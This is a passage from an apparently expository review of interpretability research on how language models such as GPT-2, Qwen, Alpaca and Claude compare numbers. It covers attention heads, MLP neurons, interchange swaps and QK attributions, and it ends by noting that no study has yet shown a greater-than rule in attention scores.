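Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the recovery on the increasing series from 67.8% to 90.3%, so the circuit is not tied to the words "lasted from", or even to dates. It also operates when the sentence calls for an earlier year, so it does not depend on reading "started" and "ended" correctly. It does not operate on the one prompt in the table that contains an explicit comparison.

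GPT-2 may use the circuit in the wrong places because of a general tendency to continue with larger numbers. In random series of four-digit numbers, GPT-2 mostly predicted a number above the last one when the series was short. The share of smaller numbers rose to half by the time the series had 20 entries. Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit was responsible for this behaviour. Ordinary text contains many dates, page numbers and lists in increasing order, so the tendency would often help GPT-2 predict the next token.

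### From one model to others

GPT-2 small is also only one model, and Hanna and colleagues name its size as a limit on their conclusions. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked the year-span task during the training of Pythia language models of several sizes. Models of different sizes tended to learn the tasks it studied after about the same number of training tokens. This suggests that the behaviour is not unique to GPT-2, although different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour.

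*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models with about a billion active parameters each. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern of attention to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, by 1 in OLMo 1B and by 5 in OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in any model. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the previous token did the most damage.

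The important heads in GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to other models, and so is a search for heads with the same attention pattern. OLMo 1B still needs attention to the start year, despite the small effect of removing the five selected heads. Its MLPs, like GPT-2's, cannot read other positions, so some head must carry the information to the last token, perhaps through an intermediate position. Other heads may share this work or take it over when the five are removed. Accuracy can also miss changes in the probabilities that leave the top answer valid.

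Xu's head ablations do not show which later layers make the comparison in these models. The argument about possible outputs still applies to all three models, because their prompts also leave out the end year, so attention scores cannot select it, whichever heads fetch the start year.

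## Number comparison in larger language models

In the year-span prompts, GPT-2's attention scores cannot compare the two years because the end year is not in the text. A question such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" contains both numbers, as the subtraction problems did, so the heads could either compare them in their attention scores or pass them to an MLP that compares them.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) put such questions to six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters to test whether different models use the same kind of circuit. Their paper, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, is from the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

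### Yes-or-no questions in six models

The prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", with random four-digit numbers. Every model gave the correct one of "Yes" and "No" the higher output score at least 98% of the time. To find the heads involved, Bhardia and colleagues ran each pair of numbers in both orders. The source run might ask "Is 1987 > 1923?", where the answer is yes, and the base run "Is 1923 > 1987?", where it is no. They copied one head's output at the last token from the source run into the base run and measured

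effect = (D_swapped − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

where D is the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". An effect of 1 would mean that this single output moves the logit difference all the way to its value in the source run.

| Model | Strongest head | Effect | Second head | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 17.11 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 24.7 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.17 |
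| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 20.1 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 0.23 | 13.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 0.08 | 38.14 | 0.07 |

Heads 24.5 and 24.7 clearly stood out in Qwen2.5-3B, where the third-strongest head had an effect of only 0.07. They were also the strongest heads for two-digit and eight-digit numbers. Each head's outputs for "yes" and "no" prompts formed separate groups along the direction in which its output varied most. Adding a multiple of this direction to the head's output shifted the logit difference roughly in proportion to the multiple and often changed the answer, so these outputs influence the model's decision.

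Bhardia and colleagues argue that the heads create the "greater than" signal rather than just pass it on. They plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varies most. In the Qwen models, the vectors for "yes" and "no" prompts overlap when they enter the strongest head's layer and separate in later layers. In Llama, they already separate at layer 13, two layers before the strongest head. In Gemma, they partly separate at layer 18, seven layers before the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localized circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many components.

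This contrast depends mainly on the plots, because the head effects do not divide the models by family. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of its second, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B, and only Gemma has no clearly strongest head. A plot of two directions can also miss a signal that lies along a third. The circuits also differ among the Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-3B, path patching identified head 20.12 as the main source of input to heads 24.5 and 24.7, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10. The strongest reported routes between heads had effects of only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B.

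All of this evidence concerns what the heads write to the residual stream. Bhardia and colleagues do not report attention patterns, QK circuits or separate swaps of queries and keys, so the study doesn't show how the heads score tokens. Reversing the two numbers changes what a head can copy and might change where it attends, and swapping the head's output tests both at once. A head that follows a ranking rule could pass these tests, but so could a head that always attends to the same token and copies an answer already stored there. The plots don't separate these cases either, because an answer that a head copies from an earlier token also appears at the last token only after that head's layer.

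### Price ranges in Alpaca

In Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, the result of a comparison does appear at an earlier token first. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

One hypothesis is that Alpaca computes two yes-or-no variables, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is below the upper bound", and says yes if both are true. Suppose the base run has a range of $2 to $7 and a price of $9, and the source run has a range of $3 to $8 and a price of $1. The answer is no in both runs, because the price is above the upper bound in the base run and below the lower bound in the source run. Copying only the upper-bound variable from the source run into the base run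 should make both variables true, so the model should say yes.

The experimenters did not know which part of Alpaca's 4,096-entry vectors might hold each variable, so they used a version of distributed alignment search (the method that trains a swap) that also learns how many directions each variable needs. Successful swaps used about 5 to 10% of the dimensions. The experiment covered seven of the model's 32 layers and every token from the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best interchange accuracy for each of four hypotheses and the approximate accuracy of swaps along random directions.

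| What the swapped part represents | Best accuracy | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The result for each bound, as two variables | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Since Alpaca is right only 85% of the time, the first two hypotheses score about as high as one could expect. The other two get less than halfway from the random score to 0.85. All four procedures would solve the task perfectly, so the model's answers alone could not have distinguished them.

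The learned directions also worked on new inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a swap of the lower-bound variable on the range $5.49 to $8.49. Its accuracy was 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. When they changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", the two-variable swap still scored 0.83. These checks matter because a swap trained on a model with random weights reached 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, but its accuracy fell to zero in the same checks.

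The experiment shows where the result of a threshold comparison appears, but it does not identify a QK mechanism that computes it. The two variables were clearest around layer 10, shortly after the price, and appeared later at the final token. The swaps changed the residual stream after the model had made the comparison. The vectors pass through several attention layers and MLPs between the tested layers 5 and 10, and any of these could have compared the price with a bound. A successful swap also does not prove that Alpaca stores a plain yes or no. A stored difference, such as the price minus the lower bound, would give the same predictions because its sign gives the answer.

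### How larger models represent the size of a number

A head's queries and keys are linear functions of the vectors it reads (apart from normalisation), so it can compare numbers most easily if the vectors encode their sizes along a direction. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, looked for such directions in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. In Mistral-7B, predicting a number's logarithm this way and converting it back gave the number with a median error of 2.3% on simple prompts and 19% in scientific papers.

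A logarithmic scale makes it harder for a ranking rule to separate large numbers. If a head scores a number k as β ln k, the number's attention weight is proportional to k^β. A β of 6.6 is enough to give the number 2 about 99% of the weight against 1. To give 580 the same share against 570, β would have to be about 264.

A probe may be able to read a number's size from a model even if the model doesn't use that information. Yuchi and colleagues asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe of the models' internal vectors identified the larger number 93.5 to 98.9% of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time. Two of the models almost always chose the second number. The models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation, so the gap is not due to a general inability to compare numbers.

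### A comparison traced through Qwen

The most detailed account of such a comparison in a larger model comes from Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 61 and 99 is", after one worked example. The model was right on all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. It appears to work as follows:

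1. Qwen reads numbers digit by digit. By layer 13, the vector at each number's last digit represents the number's size along a single direction.
2. Head 14.14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number's value, and copies its size. The two sizes now lie along nearly perpendicular directions in the same vector.
3. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers. Some of them compare the numbers within their range.
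4. Six MLP neurons in layer 15 combine these signals into one that shows which number is larger across the whole range.

The head therefore does the same job as the heads in the subtraction model and GPT-2. Its attention does not depend on which number is larger, so the head does not use its attention scores to compare the numbers.

If the source run has 99 and 61 and the base run has 12 and 61, a successful swap makes the model answer 12, even though 61 is larger. The swap transfers the fact that the first number is larger, and the model then outputs the base run's first number. This suggests that the model uses the comparison to choose a position and then copies the number from there.

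Swapping the first number's size along a trained direction in layer 13 produced the predicted first digit 94% of the time, but swapping the whole vector there did so only 7% of the time. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it as a warning sign when a part has a much larger effect than the whole, so this result is weak on its own. A whole-vector swap also replaces other information about the number, and Hindupur and colleagues treat it as a reference, not an upper limit.

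The swaps at the second number are more convincing. Just before the MLP in layer 14, the experimenters swapped only the two directions that represent the sizes. When the runs differed in the first number, the answer had the predicted first digit 81% of the time, compared with 83% after swapping the whole vector that leaves the layer. When they differed in the second number, the figures were 95% and 99%. The direction for the second number came from the main direction of variation rather than from a trained swap. Freezing the 12 neurons at their base-run values made the two-direction swap much less effective, which supports the claim that the comparison happens in the MLPs. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that this is the only route, since other components could do the same work if this route were removed.

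This account suggests that the strongest head in the yes-or-no study may only bring the answer to the last token, rather than compare the numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, that head is in layer 18 for "Is 1923 > 1987?", but in the maximum task the MLPs have finished the comparison by layer 15, at the second number's position. The studies used different prompts, and only one used the instruction-tuned model, so this reading needs a test. An experimenter could swap the layer-15 signal at the second number in a yes-or-no prompt and check whether the output of the layer-18 head changes.

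### Attending to the largest of three numbers

With three numbers, the same model does contain a head, 20.27, that attends from the last token to the largest number. At each number after the first, earlier MLPs store a yes-or-no signal for whether that number is the largest so far.

The head may produce this attention pattern, which looks like a ranking rule, without reading the sizes of the numbers. In the list 40, 70, 55, the signal is yes at 70 and no at 55, so a head that attends to the most recent yes will find the maximum. In the list 40, 70, 90, the signal is yes at both 70 and 90, and the most recent yes is again at the maximum. If the first number is the largest, no later number has a yes, so the model needs a separate signal. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model might read the signals in this order, but they leave the head's mechanism to future work.

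A key swap could settle the question. In the list 40, 70, 90, the experimenter would change the signal at 90 from yes to no, only in the vector from which this head computes its key, and leave the number's size unchanged. The head's attention should move to 70 if it uses the signals, and stay on 90 if it ranks sizes.

The evidence is also weaker for three numbers than for two. Many of the swaps did not change the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues instead measured how far the swaps moved the output scores.

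### When numbers have units

Models can also get wrong answers when they combine comparisons. For example, 110 cm has a larger number than 1.2 m but a smaller unit, and is the shorter length. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on such pairs in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were nearly equal.

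To explain the errors, the researchers fitted linear formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the true difference between the quantities, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 69% of the variation overall but only 2% among nearly equal pairs. Two simpler cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together accounted for 82% overall and 76% among nearly equal pairs. The model therefore seems to rely more on weighing these two cues than on converting both lengths to the same unit.

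Swapping experiments support this account. Swapping the learned parts of the model's vectors that represent the differences in number and unit changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping the parts that represent the converted lengths. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit. As in Alpaca, the swaps show where the model holds these differences but do not identify the heads or MLPs that compute them.

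### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

To find a comparison in a large model's attention scores, researchers need to know which information in the query and key produces a high score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding this information, called QK attributions, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each residual-stream vector as a sum of a small number of features. Each feature is a direction that researchers can often label by reading the texts that activate it.

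Suppose the query token's vector is the sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the key token's vector is the sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. With M again as the matrix that combines W_Q and W_K, the score is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ M gⱼ)

apart from the scaling by √d, constant terms and the part of each vector that the features miss. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features.

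The closest numerical example is the prompt "18+5=23?", which Claude answers with "Yes", or "No" if 6 replaces 5. Some heads attend more strongly from 23 to the second number in the sum when the statement is correct, and others do so when it is wrong. At the token 23, a feature for numbers that are 5 apart raises the first group's attention scores when paired with a feature for 5 and lowers them when paired with a feature for 6. The scores therefore depend on whether the second number matches the difference between the other two, not on which number is larger.

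Kamath and colleagues confirmed the attributions for a similar mechanism, which checks the color of a banana, by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the query input of the relevant heads. The heads' attention shifted, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

### What would establish a greater-than rule

A head that only ranks numbers can produce attributions that look like a greater-than rule. The table shows invented scores for the key tokens 4, 9 and 13, each summed over all the feature pairs involved.

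| Rule | Query | 4 | 9 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key minus query | 6 | −2 | 3 | 7 |
| Key minus query | 11 | −7 | −2 | 2 |
| Cut-off at the query | 6 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cut-off at the query | 11 | −3 | −3 | 3 |

Under both rules, the score is positive exactly when the key is larger than the query. But any rule that only subtracts the query, such as the first, gives the same attention weights for both queries unless there is a reference token. A study would therefore have to report how the differences between keys change with the query. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain the competition between positions.

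The study would also have to cover many numbers, as a head examined in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows. Claude's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into a 1 and the remaining three digits, and this head attends from the three digits back to the 1. Attributions for individual years suggested that it does this across the whole range. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. This is a numerical cut-off, but a fixed one, and Luger and colleagues do not explain where it comes from.

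They tested another head more systematically, with 185 sentences that each list five cities and wrongly place one of them in a given country. In 98% of them, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A comparable test for "greater than" would cover all pairs of numbers in a range and check whether the attention changes at the query's value.

The key-side features would have to represent the number's size rather than a stored result such as "largest so far". Finally, changing the number feature from 6 to 11 only in the input to the head's query should move attention from 9 to 13 and change the model's answer accordingly. Later heads may compensate for such a change. In another example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10% of the model's heads to change its prediction, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention.

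As of October 2026, no published study appears to have shown a greater-than rule in the attention scores of a large language model in this way.
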